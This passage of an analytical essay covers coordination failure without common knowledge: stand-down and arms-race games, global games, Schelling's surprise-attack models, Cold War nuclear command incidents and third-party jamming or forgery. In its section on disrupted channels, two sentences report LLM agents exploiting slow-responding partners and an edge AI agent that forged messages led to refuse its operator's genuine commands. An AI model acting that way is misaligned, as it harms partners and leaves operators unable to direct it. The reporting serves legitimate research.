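This second problem arises only when the code includes a record of what the agent has observed, so it is consistent with the argument of this section. A copy of A's program made before he sees the state contains his strategy but nothing about the state. If the copy is made afterwards, it may contain both, but it has to reach B over the channel like any other message.

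DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for an agent's strategy separate from the code that holds its private information. Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other fully and report only what both agree to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes everything inside it. The box would protect the agents' secrets, but its reports still have to reach the agents outside. If that link can fail, A again cannot tell whether B has learned the state.

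## Whether missing common knowledge favours escalation or inaction

In the generals' story, a lack of common knowledge keeps the peace because both armies take the safe action, which is to stay in camp. The theorems don't require the safe action to be peaceful. If the safe action is to stay armed, the same lack of common knowledge can keep two enemies armed even when both want peace.

### The stand-down game

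Suppose two armies, A and B, face each other across a border, and raiders may be hiding in the hills between them. An army that stands down loses 2 if the raiders are there or if the other army stays armed. If the raiders have gone and both armies stand down, each gains 1. An army that stays armed always gets 0. Only A's scouts can find out whether the raiders have gone. If they have, A's computer sends B a message, and the usual automatic confirmations follow.

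This is the electronic mail game with the actions renamed. The payoffs are the same, so the same induction shows that both armies stay armed however many messages arrive, even though a single message is enough for both to know that the raiders have gone. Vanderschraaf and Sillari label the safe action with a letter, and their proof works whatever action the letter stands for.

The coordinated attack theorem also favours neither escalation nor inaction. Under a protocol that guarantees agreement, the two sides can never arrange to abandon their default, whether that is staying armed or attacking at dawn.

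### Risk dominance

In some of the models below, the payoff of the safe action depends on what the other agent does, so M and L need more general definitions. M is now what an agent gains by choosing the joint action over the safe one when the other takes the joint action, and L is what he loses by that choice when the other plays safe. As before, he should take the joint action if he believes the other will do so with probability greater than L/(M + L).

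When both agents have the same payoffs, the risk-dominant action is the one that is best if the other agent is equally likely to take either action. This is the joint action if M is greater than L, and the safe action if L is greater than M. When their payoffs differ, the joint action is risk-dominant if the product of their M values is greater than the product of their L values. For example, if A has M = 4 and L = 1 while B has M = 1 and L = 2, the products are 4 and 2, so the joint action is risk-dominant, although B would play safe if A were equally likely to take either action.

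In the stand-down game, staying armed is risk-dominant because L is twice M. But risk dominance alone does not make either army stay armed, since both could stand down if they had common knowledge that the raiders had gone. The induction also requires an agent with a dominant action, meaning one that is best whatever the other does.

A is in this position when his count is 0, because he knows that the raiders are there. By induction, even types who would gladly stand down if the other did are cautious too.

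Standing down is not dominant at any message count, so it does not have to spread from the other end. This is why always playing safe remained an equilibrium of the electronic mail game even when the penalty for acting alone was only 0.5.

### Global games

Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, studied what happens when each agent observes the payoffs with a small error. The main example in Morris and Shin's *Global Games* (2000) is a choice about whether to invest, but it applies equally well to the two armies. If both stand down, each gets θ, the value of peace. An army that stands down alone gets θ − 1, and one that stays armed gets 0.

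If θ is below 0, staying armed is dominant, and if θ is above 1, standing down is dominant. In between, both armies staying armed and both standing down are equilibria, with M = θ and L = 1 − θ. Each army has only an estimate of θ, with its own random error, and no value of θ is more likely than another beforehand.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. An army whose estimate is below 0 stays armed. If A's estimate is 0.1, he thinks there is a 24 per cent chance that B's is below 0, so his expected payoff from standing down is at most 0.1 − 0.24 = −0.14. He therefore stays armed too, and B has to take this into account. Similar reasoning starts from estimates above 1, where an army always stands down. The table shows which estimates lead to each choice after each round of reasoning.

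| Round of reasoning | An army stays armed if its estimate is below | An army stands down if its estimate is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| No limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The armies switch between the two choices at 1/2, where M equals L. If both armies switch at some estimate k, an army whose estimate is exactly k thinks the other's is equally likely to be above or below it. Standing down is then worth k − 1/2 on average, so the armies can only switch at 1/2, however small the errors are. Van Damme and Carlsson prove more generally that in games with two players and two actions, the players must choose the risk-dominant action as the errors vanish.

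If both estimates are 0.4, the armies stay armed although both would gain from peace. Morris and Shin show that if the errors in the estimates are small enough, each army is nearly certain that θ is above 0.2, nearly certain that the other is nearly certain of this, and so on for any finite number of levels. If it were common knowledge that θ is above 0.2, standing down together would be an equilibrium. If both estimates are 0.6, both armies stand down, although they have no more common knowledge than in the first case and an army that stood down alone would lose about 0.4. In this game, uncertainty about each other's estimates leads the armies to whichever of war and peace is risk-dominant.

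As in the electronic mail game, the armies lack common p-belief. For any p above one half, they never have common p-belief that θ exceeds a given value.

Armies can reach the same result without reasoning through all these rounds. Morris and Shin suggest that each side assume the other is equally likely to take either action, then choose the best response. They also concede that the model assumes common knowledge of how the errors arise, which is hard to defend when the purpose was to avoid assuming common knowledge of the payoffs. In a later presentation, *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (2007), they also list the objection that public information, such as a market price, can bring back several equilibria. The result is therefore most convincing for agents who rely mainly on private estimates.

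### Fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could reason their way into a war neither wanted. In the version included in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), his example is a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

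In Schelling's first model, each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. A side that attacks alone gets 0.5, and its victim gets −0.5. Here the joint action is to hold fire and the safe action is to attack, so M and L are both 0.5. Each side has a known probability of attacking by mistake or irrationally even when it has decided to hold fire.

If this probability is 0.2 for both sides, each expects a payoff of 0.64 if both decide to hold fire but only 0.4 if it attacks instead, so both hold fire. If the probability rises above 0.5 for either side, the other attacks in self-defence, and both know it. Schelling had expected fear to build on itself, but in this model it does not, because the known risk either justifies an attack by itself or gives neither side any further reason for fear.

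A player can gain by reducing his own ability to surprise the enemy. If B's probability of an irrational attack is 0.6 and A's is 0.2, A attacks, and both get 0. But if A cannot surprise B, he gains nothing by attacking, so he prefers to hold fire. His expected payoff rises to 0.08, and B does much better too. Schelling concludes that it can be worth paying to improve an enemy's warning system, just as one business partner might buy the other a padlock for their shared vault.

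Fear does build on itself if it directly changes the probability of an attack. A householder who is nervous about a burglar is more likely to shoot, which makes the burglar more nervous and more likely to shoot too. Schelling found that the same can happen between rational governments if their warning systems can mistake a seagull for a bomber, or the reverse. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will retaliate on weaker evidence. This makes a false alarm more likely, so its enemy has more to fear and does the same. Depending on the numbers, the process either settles down or ends in an attack.

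This second model assumes that each government responds to the current danger without considering how its response will affect the other. Schelling also notes an opposite effect. The householder has less reason to shoot first if he thinks the burglar may have forgotten to load his gun.

### Arms races between governments that want peace

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show how fear can spread when neither side knows how aggressive the other is. Two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A government that builds pays a cost c, and gains µ if the other does not build. A government that does not build loses d if the other does.

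Each government knows only its own cost of building weapons, which may include political and moral costs as well as money. The two costs are independent, and d is greater than the highest possible cost. A government with a cost below µ is better off building whatever the other does. A government with a higher cost would prefer that neither build, but wants weapons if the other has them.

Suppose d = 10, µ = 0.08, and costs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8. Only 1 per cent of governments are then sure to build. But governments with slightly higher costs will build in case they face one of these, which gives governments with still higher costs a reason to build too.

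| Step | A government builds if its cost is below | Probability that it builds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 11% |
| 10 | 3.22 | 40% |
| 14 | 8 | 100% |

The only equilibrium is an arms race, even though 99 per cent of governments would rather avoid one. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens for every positive µ, the gain from arming alone, if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c of building. Here d is the loss from being unarmed when the other side arms, and F(c) is the probability that a government's cost is at most c. Under this condition, each group of governments that decides to build is large enough to make those with slightly higher costs build too.

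If low costs are rare, the fear stops spreading. Suppose F(c) is (c/8)² and µ is 0.8, so that 1 per cent of governments are again sure to build. There is now an equilibrium in which only 1.3 per cent build, although an arms race is still an equilibrium.

Risk dominance does not determine the outcome in this model. With the numbers in the table, a government with a cost of 6 has M = 5.92 and L = 4, so it would not build at even odds, but it does build because by then it expects most other governments to build. A government learns nothing about the other's cost from its own, whereas in van Damme and Carlsson's model, an army that wants peace can infer from its own estimate that the other probably wants it too.

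The fear also has to be mutual. If A's cost were common knowledge, B would know that A builds only if that cost is below 0.18. In one equilibrium, B would then build only if its own cost were below µ, and an arms race would be unlikely.

Governments can sometimes avoid an arms race by talking, even though each wants the other to disarm and so has a reason to sound peaceful. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, each government publicly says "Hawk" or "Dove". The most peaceful governments say "Dove", and so do the most aggressive, to hide their intentions. Those in between say "Hawk", because above all they want to know what the other will do. If both say "Hawk", neither builds weapons, and if the messages differ, both do.

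After two "Dove" messages, a peaceful government knows that the other side is not an intermediate type, between peaceful and aggressive. The other side could still be aggressive, but such types are too rare to make the peaceful government build weapons. If governments that would build whatever the other side did are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from one to nearly zero. This works because the messages reveal something about each side's preferences, and both messages must arrive. Baliga and Sjöström point out that talking would not solve Schelling's problem of false alarms.

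### When more weapons make peace harder

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) shows that more powerful weapons, which make war worse for everyone, deter it if both sides know exactly what peace is worth, but may not if each side has a slightly different estimate.

In their model, two groups decide in each period whether to attack. Lasting peace is worth V in total to each group. A group gets F if it attacks first, S if it is attacked first, and W if both attack at once, with F > W > S. With complete information, peace is possible if V is at least F. With small errors in the groups' estimates, peace is possible only if it is risk-dominant, which requires V − F > W − S, or M > L in the terms used here.

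Adding weapons lowers F, so a surprise attack becomes less tempting. But adding weapons may lower S much more, which makes waiting more dangerous. The table gives an example with V = 10.

| Weapons | F | W | S | M = V − F | L = W − S | Is peace possible with small errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| More | 6 | 2 | −3 | 4 | 5 | No |
| Enough to destroy both sides | −18 | −20 | −21 | 28 | 1 | Yes |

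With complete information, peace would be possible in all three rows. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this may explain why nuclear weapons seem to have deterred war between the superpowers while semi-automatic weapons have fuelled civil wars.

Unequal strength can help for the same reason. A much stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack, and a much weaker one gains little by attacking first, so L falls for both. The weaker group must still have enough weapons to deter an attack. Peacekeepers who arrive late can also help by limiting the losses of the group that was attacked, but they reduce the losses from attacking first too. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that the promise of late intervention helps most when the victim's disadvantage would otherwise grow as the war went on.

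### Predicting the direction

Judging by these models, we can predict which way coordination will fail from the default action, the sizes of M and L, and the extreme type that each side fears.

Agents who doubt each other choose the action that protects them if the other does not cooperate. Missing common knowledge therefore leads to inaction when that action is holding back, as with the generals who stay in camp, and to escalation when it is attacking, as with two gunmen who shoot because each fears the other will.

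Doubt favours the safe action when L, the loss from acting alone, is greater than M, the gain from acting together. It favours the joint action when M is greater. Either effect needs a starting point. Playing safe can spread if each side suspects that the other may be a type who never takes the joint action, and the joint action can spread if each suspects that the other may be a type who always takes it. Lederman's fanatic general is an example of the second type, since the suspicion that he exists can make it rational for an ordinary general to attack.

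| Safe action | Joint action | L is greater than M, and each fears a type who never joins in | M is greater than L, and each suspects a type who always joins in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in camp | Attack | Neither attacks | Both attack |
| Stay armed | Stand down | Both stay armed | Both stand down |
| Strike first | Hold fire | Both strike | Both hold fire |

If each side suspects both extreme types, as in van Damme and Carlsson's model, whether M or L is larger determines whether the sides escalate or do nothing. This prediction is less reliable when a side can infer nothing about the other's situation from its own. In the arms race example, many governments build even though their M is greater than their L, because enough other governments lie between them and the feared type. The size of L also matters less if messages can create common p-belief at the level the agents need.

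The rule applies only if expecting hostility makes a side more hostile. According to *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019), this happens when conflict does little damage to either side and the advantage of moving first is large. Otherwise, a side that expects aggression tends to back down to avoid a damaging fight.

#### The naval holiday

In 1912, Winston Churchill proposed that Britain and Germany take a "naval holiday" in 1913 from their race to build battleships. The safe action was to keep building, and the joint action was to pause. A country that paused alone would fall behind at sea, which Britain in particular could hardly risk, while a joint pause would mainly save money. If each also feared that the other would build regardless, the rule predicts that neither would pause. Baliga and Sjöström recount that Germany responded hawkishly and the arms race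 continued.

The outcome fits the prediction but is weak evidence that missing common knowledge caused it. Germany received the proposal and may have preferred to keep building whatever Britain did, in which case common knowledge would not have produced a pause.

#### The outbreak of war in 1914

The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Baliga and Sjöström quote, argued that each continental power in 1914 believed striking first would bring a major military advantage. Waiting to learn the other side's intentions could mean defeat, so even a country that preferred peace was under great pressure to attack. On this account, attacking was the safe action, so the rule predicts escalation. L was the difference between fighting on equal terms and suffering the first blow, and the feared type was a neighbour already determined on war.

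This explanation requires M to be positive, meaning each power preferred peace to a successful first strike. Baliga and Sjöström warn that if the advantage of striking first is large enough, the game is more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side attacks even if it is sure the other will wait. In that case, common knowledge of everyone's intentions would not have prevented the war.

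## Military units cut off from communications

A military unit that loses contact with its headquarters may have to judge from the silence whether a war has begun. An enemy attack can cut communications, but so can a storm or a broken cable. The unit's next action depends on how it interprets the silence, unless its orders specify what to do when it hears nothing.

### What a missed signal implies

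Suppose a submarine listens for a signal from its headquarters once a day. Let p be the probability that the captain gave to war before today's check, w the probability that a check fails in wartime, and f the probability that it fails in peacetime. If he hears nothing, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of war as

pw / (pw + (1 − p)f).

In an invented example, checks fail 90 per cent of the time in war and 1 per cent of the time in peace. A failed check is then 90 times as likely in war as in peace, but the captain's conclusion also depends on p.

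| Situation | Probability of war before the check | If no signal arrives | If the signal arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet times | 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Tension | 1% | 48% | 0.1% |
| Crisis | 5% | 83% | 0.5% |

A missed signal in quiet times almost certainly means a fault, because faults are much more common than wars. War becomes the more likely explanation during a crisis.

Headquarters cannot tell that the signal was lost, so in a crisis it may not realise that one of its captains now thinks war has probably begun.

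If no signal had been due, the captain would have learned nothing from the silence, just as A learns nothing from silence in the one-message plan for the electronic mail game.

Even a high probability of war may not justify an attack. Suppose that attacking in peacetime would be 100 times as bad as failing to attack in wartime. The captain should then attack only if he is more than 99 per cent sure of war, so 83 per cent is far too low. Precautions require much less confidence. If preparing needlessly is a thousandth as bad as being unprepared in a war, the captain should prepare whenever the probability of war is above about 0.1 per cent. A single missed signal is enough to justify preparing, even in quiet times.

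### Why repeated silences are not independent

If the captain missed a second signal the next day, and the two failures were independent, the second would multiply the odds of war by 90 again. In quiet times, the probability of war would rise from 0.9 per cent to 45 per cent, and a third missed signal would raise it to 99 per cent.

But an aerial that is broken today will probably still be broken tomorrow. Suppose that after one missed signal, the next is also missed 95 per cent of the time in peace and 99 per cent in war. A second missed signal is then almost as likely in peace as in war, so the probability of war stays at about 0.9 per cent.

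A commander can make the same mistake with several channels. Three lines that each fail 1 per cent of the time would fail together only one time in a million if they were independent. If all three pass through a junction that fails one time in a thousand, they fail together about a thousand times as often. Suppose the probability of war was 1 in 10,000 beforehand, and a war would cut all three lines with probability 0.9. A commander who finds all three dead and thinks they fail independently will conclude that war is 99 per cent likely, but the correct figure is about 8 per cent.

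To learn more, a unit has to check something that would not fail for the same reason. For example, a captain who can still pick up foreign radio stations knows that his aerial works.

### Two rules for acting on silence

Planners can spare a unit these calculations by fixing its default action in advance. The unit can follow a positive-order rule, acting only if it receives an order to act, or an act-unless-told rule, acting unless it receives an order to stop.

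A unit that needs a positive order to act will stay out of a war if the order fails to arrive, while a unit that acts unless told otherwise will attack in peacetime if the order to stop fails to arrive. No rule can exclude both errors when messages can be lost, because a unit that hears nothing must do the same thing whatever caused the silence.

### Bombers that turned back unless ordered on

In 1958, the US Air Force's Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the country's long-range nuclear bombers, adopted a positive-order rule called "Fail Safe". The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* reproduces the Air Force's explanation of the rule to the other service chiefs. On warning of an attack, crews would take off towards their targets, but they would turn back at a given point unless they had received the "go" word.

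In tests, the order to go reached 95 per cent of the aircraft. The table shows what this would mean for 100 bombers under each rule, assuming that an order to stop would fail to arrive equally often.

| Rule | Headquarters wants an attack | The warning was false |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only if ordered | About 5 turn back by mistake | All turn back |
| Attack unless told to stop | All attack | About 5 attack by mistake |

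Under the positive-order rule, the United States would lose a small part of its attack. If bombers instead continued unless ordered to stop, a false warning could start a nuclear war. If each of the 100 bombers independently had a 5 per cent chance of missing the order to stop, the chance of at least one missing it would be 99.4 per cent.

Soviet commanders who detected bombers launched under Fail Safe could not have known that the crews would turn back unless they received another order. The memorandum overlooked this when it claimed that launching the bombers carried not "the slightest risk" if the warning proved false.

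Sources differ on what the crews did if they received no further orders. The memorandum and Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* describe crews who turned back automatically. Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, describes bombers that circled near Soviet territory until ordered either to attack or to return. In both versions, no bomber would have gone on to its target without an order.

SAC also gave its crews a way to check their radio contact with headquarters. In an operation called Head Start, from September to December 1958, it flew nuclear-armed B-52 bombers around the clock from a base in Maine. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, headquarters frequently sent the crews test messages that required no answer. A crew that kept hearing these messages knew that its radio worked, so if it heard no attack order, headquarters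 had probably not sent one. Headquarters did not learn whether each message arrived, but under a positive-order rule it did not need to know this to prevent an accidental attack.

No such rule was possible for long-range missiles, since nobody could call them back after launch. Burr describes a 1960 study for the US National Security Council that questioned whether the country should ever launch missiles based only on a warning system. The study favoured a "bomb alarm system" that would report actual nuclear explosions. With such an alarm, commanders would not have to infer an attack from a dead line or an uncertain radar signal.

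### The failed lines of November 1961

At five o'clock one morning in late 1961, during the Berlin crisis, a signal board at Strategic Air Command (SAC) headquarters in Omaha showed that something was wrong with the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System. The system was a set of radar stations that watched for missiles coming over the Arctic. SAC officers tried to contact Air Defense Command in Colorado Springs, but the lines there were dead too.

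Fryklund (1962) reported the incident the following April in the Washington Star article *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*. The officers could think of two explanations, and both seemed unlikely. Destroying the radar stations would have been a logical way for the Soviet Union to begin an attack, but US intelligence had seen no preparations for one. An equipment fault seemed impossible in theory, because the links had several backup circuits.

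Soviet missiles could have landed within 15 minutes of crossing the Arctic, so General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, ordered every bomber on alert to move to the runway and prepare to take off before he knew which explanation was right. The links came back after just over four minutes, and SAC learned that nobody had attacked the radar stations or Colorado Springs. It let the bombers finish moving to the runways as a precaution, then returned them to routine alert.

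The backup lines all ran through one point, where the fault had occurred, so the failure of several lines was much weaker evidence of an attack than the officers had thought. They had made the same mistake as the commander in the example of the three lines. The error did little harm because Power had ordered only a precaution that he could reverse. According to Fryklund, even if Power had ordered the bombers to take off, they would have returned to base unless they received a further order. That would have given SAC and the civilian leadership at least two hours to check the alarm.

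Later accounts date the incident to 24 November 1961 but disagree about other details. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* mentions three radar sites, while Fryklund mentions two. The blog Disaster-Wise (2014) blames a telephone technician's error at a microwave relay and says SAC used short-wave radio to establish that there had been no attack. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* blames a telephone company's switch and credits a US bomber that contacted one of the radar stations directly.

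Fryklund wrote within months of the incident but drew on Pentagon officials who wanted to reassure the public and would not disclose the exact cause. The later accounts are brief summaries. Those that give a cause agree that one fault cut several links at once. They leave it unclear how SAC learned that the radar stations were safe.

In May 1967, according to CBS News, a series of solar bursts degraded the radio that SAC used to talk to its aircraft, and then the early-warning radars, without any fault in the equipment. National Geographic reports that SAC officers had less than 30 minutes to decide whether the cause was natural or a Soviet attempt to hide an attack. They could still telephone the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs and the Pentagon. A solar observatory in Massachusetts had also reported unprecedented radio emissions from the sun, which could explain both failures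 without a Soviet attack.

### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 may have come close to using a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was one of four that had left the Kola Bay for Cuba on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo. US ships and aircraft pursued B-59 until its batteries ran down, and that night it had to surface to charge them.

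Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, gave the only public account by someone who was on the conning tower. The National Security Archive (2022) published it in English. Aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres overhead, shone searchlights at the submarine and fired their cannon. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, was blinded and could not understand what was happening. Arkhipov said in 1997 that Savitsky could have ordered an emergency dive without thinking. Once the submarine was underwater, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had fired at it or past it. The crew would have assumed they were at war, and in war the captain had authority to use his weapons.

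Arkhipov presented this only as something that could have happened. But Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said in a 2012 interview that Savitsky believed war had started, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. B-59 signalled to the Americans to stop their provocations, and the next day it dived and escaped.

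Several other officers reported that Savitsky called for the torpedo, but neither they nor Ketov witnessed the exchange on the tower. The Archive calls the account by Vadim Orlov, who headed the submarine's radio intercept unit, controversial. Arkhipov had reasons to play the incident down, since he regarded the press reports about it as part of a campaign to discredit the Soviet armed forces. The commanders' draft report from December 1962 does not mention any incident on B-59. On this evidence, Savitsky probably gave the order, but his exact words and how close he came to firing are uncertain.

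Savitsky reacted to what he saw and heard on the surface, and none of these accounts attributes his belief that war had begun to radio silence. He had spent weeks at sea in extreme heat, with repeated equipment failures (National Security Archive, 2012). Isolation would have mattered more if he had dived, because the crew could no longer have seen that the Americans were only signalling. Arkhipov's observation and the exchange of signals prevented the dive.

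### Britain's letters of last resort

A British submarine captain who thinks a nuclear attack has destroyed his government may eventually open a letter from the prime minister. Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who was responsible for nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, explains the system in *United Kingdom*.

In normal circumstances, a British submarine may launch its missiles only on the order of the prime minister, or of a nominated deputy if the prime minister has died. A submarine on patrol avoids transmitting because this could reveal its position, so the government cannot rely on a reply to confirm that an order arrived. It sends the order by several routes to improve the chance that it arrives, much as a general might send several messengers.

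An enemy might hope to escape retaliation by destroying both the leadership and its means of sending orders. To prevent this, each new prime minister writes a letter to the captain of every missile submarine, with instructions for such a case. Nobody else knows what it says. If communications go silent, the captain turns to the letter, which may tell him not to retaliate. But an enemy cannot count on that, and Gower argues that the uncertainty is itself a deterrent.

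The captain may open the letter only after a long process, most of which remains secret. Arms Control Wonk (2007) relays the historian Peter Hennessy's account that one of the last steps is to check, over several days, whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting its morning news programme, *Today*. This is a better test than waiting for another naval message, because the BBC and the navy are unlikely to go off the air for the same peacetime reason. The captain would still need to check that his own receiver worked.

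In 1983, the captain of a British Polaris submarine was to open a letter from the commander of the fleet if there had been an obvious nuclear attack on Britain or if all naval communications from the country had stopped for four hours. That letter set out the conditions for opening a second letter, from the prime minister, so four hours of silence was not enough by itself to authorise a launch.

A submarine can use such a slow procedure because it is hard to find, so its missiles will probably still be there in a few days. Power had to decide within minutes because a missile attack could have destroyed his bombers on the ground.

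The instructions in the letters are harder to confirm. In 2016, the Guardian reported that the options were said to include retaliating, going to Australia, accepting US command and using one's own judgement. Pashby (2026), in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*, asked the Ministry of Defence for documents about these options. The ministry replied in July 2026 that it had none, and that the Cabinet Office administers the letters. The ministry also does not keep old letters after a new prime minister replaces them. There is no public record of a captain opening a letter because of an attack, so nobody outside the navy can say how well the checks would work.

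### The Soviet Perimeter system

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. The best-known description comes from Valery Yarynich, a former officer in the Soviet missile forces. The leadership first had to activate the system in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the leadership failed, authority to launch passed to officers in a protected bunker. They could fire rockets that would transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

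On this account, silence alone was not enough for a launch, and a communications fault like the one in 1961 would not have met the other conditions. Yarynich said that the officers in the bunker made the final decision, although popular descriptions often portray Perimeter as a fully automatic "dead hand". Official secrecy makes both versions hard to check.

### Soldiers who missed the end of a war

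Isolated units can also continue a war that has ended. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer on the Philippine island of Lubang, went on fighting the Second World War until 1974. His superiors had ordered him not to surrender, so he would keep fighting unless they told him to stop. He and his companions killed a number of islanders after the war ended.

Leaflets announcing Japan's surrender reached Onoda, and search parties later tried to persuade him to come out, but he believed that both were enemy tricks. If he thought the enemy was as likely to drop such leaflets during the war as after it, then by Bayes' rule the leaflets gave him no evidence that the war had ended.

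Onoda surrendered in March 1974, after his former commander, Yoshimi Taniguchi, travelled to Lubang and ordered him to stop fighting. Taniguchi brought the same news as the leaflets, but Onoda knew him and accepted that the order was genuine.

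## Third parties who disrupt the channel

Hiroo Onoda dismissed leaflets that truthfully announced Japan's surrender because an enemy could have forged them. Unlike random faults, a third party who wants two agents to fail can forge messages and choose which ones to stop, and when.

### Dropped, delayed, altered and forged messages

A disrupter can drop, delay or alter a message, or forge one in someone else's name. Authentication deals with alteration and forgery. The sender adds a signature that only he can produce and that depends on every word of the message, so the recipient can recognise and discard altered or forged messages.

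| Interference | What B gets without authentication | What B gets with authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping | Nothing | Nothing |
| Delaying | A genuine message, perhaps too late | The same |
| Altering | A message with false content | A message he knows he should discard |
| Forging | A message that A never sent | A message he knows he should discard |

If messages are authenticated, B can detect an altered message and discard it. He then knows that someone is interfering, but he is otherwise no better informed than if the message had been lost. Authentication therefore prevents a third party from deceiving the agents, but they still cannot guarantee joint action because messages can still be lost.

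If the signed text includes a date, a disrupter cannot record Monday's order to attack and pass it off as new on Thursday. The date does not prevent delays, though, and delays can also affect how agents treat each other. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) simulated a prisoner's dilemma between AI agents built on large language models. As the delay grew, the agents began, without being told to, to exploit partners who responded slowly.

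Without authentication, forgeries can also discredit genuine messages. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (2026) describes a test in which forged messages led an AI agent to refuse its operator's real commands until the operator reached it through a separate, trusted channel.

### Why chosen losses are worse than random ones

Sending ten messengers instead of one helps when messengers are lost by chance, because one may get through even if the others don't. But an adversary who watches every road can catch all ten every night, so extra messengers help against him only if he can't stop them all.

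An adversary can also pick the pattern of message losses that makes one general attack alone, even if that pattern would almost never occur by chance. The lowest probability of disagreement that two generals can guarantee is therefore much higher against an adversary than with random losses.

An adversary also has the advantage of choosing when to disrupt the channel. Random faults mostly happen on days when nothing important is going on, but an adversary can leave a channel alone for years and cut it on the one day that matters. The agents can therefore infer little from the channel's past record about whether it will work when they need it.

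### What silence means when someone may be jamming

Suppose A and B play the electronic mail game with the one-message plan, in which A sends a single message if the state is good. If 10 per cent of messages are lost at random and B hears nothing, he thinks the state is good with probability 1/11. If a disrupter blocks every message, B hears nothing in either state, so silence leaves the probability at one half. He still plays safe, since he would need to be more than two-thirds confident that the state is good.

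A knows that the state is good, but he takes the joint action only if he is at least two-thirds confident that his message will arrive. If 10 per cent of messages are lost at random, he stops taking the joint action once he thinks there is more than a 26 per cent chance that someone will block the message, even if there is no disrupter.

The submarine captain who listens for a daily signal should infer much less from silence if he knows about the jamming. Without a jammer, a missed signal during a crisis raised his probability of war from 5 to 83 per cent. If he knows that a third party jams the signal on half of all days, in war and peace alike, a missed signal raises it to only 9 per cent, because silence is then common in peacetime too.

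The captain may therefore dismiss a silence that a real war has caused. If he does not suspect jamming, he makes the opposite mistake and treats a silence caused by the jammer as a sign of war. If he thinks the jammer works for the enemy and would act just before an attack, silence is again strong evidence of war.

### The silence dilemma

When faults are random, planners can estimate how often each default action will go wrong, but a disrupter can make either one go wrong whenever he likes. He can cut the channel to keep both sides from acting if silence means hold, or to start a fight if silence means act.

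Under the US Air Force's Fail Safe procedure, bomber crews were to attack only if ordered to, so an opponent able to jam every radio could have turned back the whole force. If crews had instead been told to attack unless recalled, the same jamming could have sent them all on to their targets after a false alarm.

Two armies that agree to a truce must decide whether it lapses or continues when they hear nothing from each other. If it lapses unless both sides renew it every week, a third party can end it by blocking the renewals. If it continues until one side cancels it, the third party can stop a side with good reason to cancel from giving notice. Giving each army a different default doesn't solve the problem, because when messages are blocked, one army will resume fighting while the other still observes the truce.

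The dilemma also remains with Varghese and Lynch's random key. The key limits the adversary's chance of making one general attack alone to 1/R, but the adversary can still keep both generals in camp by blocking every message.

Planners who mainly fear a third party that wants a war should have their forces hold fire when they hear nothing. But an enemy who knows this can cut communications just before he attacks, hoping that his victim won't respond. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study based on wargames, finds that vulnerable command systems encourage states to delegate the authority to launch in advance or to automate it. Both move a state towards launching when it hears nothing, which is what a third party who wants a war would hope for. The study finds that states' overconfidence in their own cyber weapons is a greater danger, because it encourages more aggressive attacks on enemy nuclear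 forces.

A unit with enough time can respond to silence by checking other sources. If a British submarine captain spends several days looking for signs that Britain has survived, a disrupter must silence all those sources too, and keep them silent. A commander whose forces may be destroyed within minutes does not have time to check.

### Catalytic war

In a catalytic war, a third party provokes two others into fighting each other. Strategists discussed the idea during the Cold War, but many people considered it unworkable. Johnson argues in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that digital technology is making such a war more plausible, and easier for terrorists and other non-state groups to attempt.

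Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, points out that a country in a confrontation might mistakenly blame its opponent for a third party's cyber operation. The third party may not want a war, since an operation that leads to escalation can look fairly harmless to whoever launches it. Malware planted in a non-nuclear system might also spread to a nuclear one by accident.

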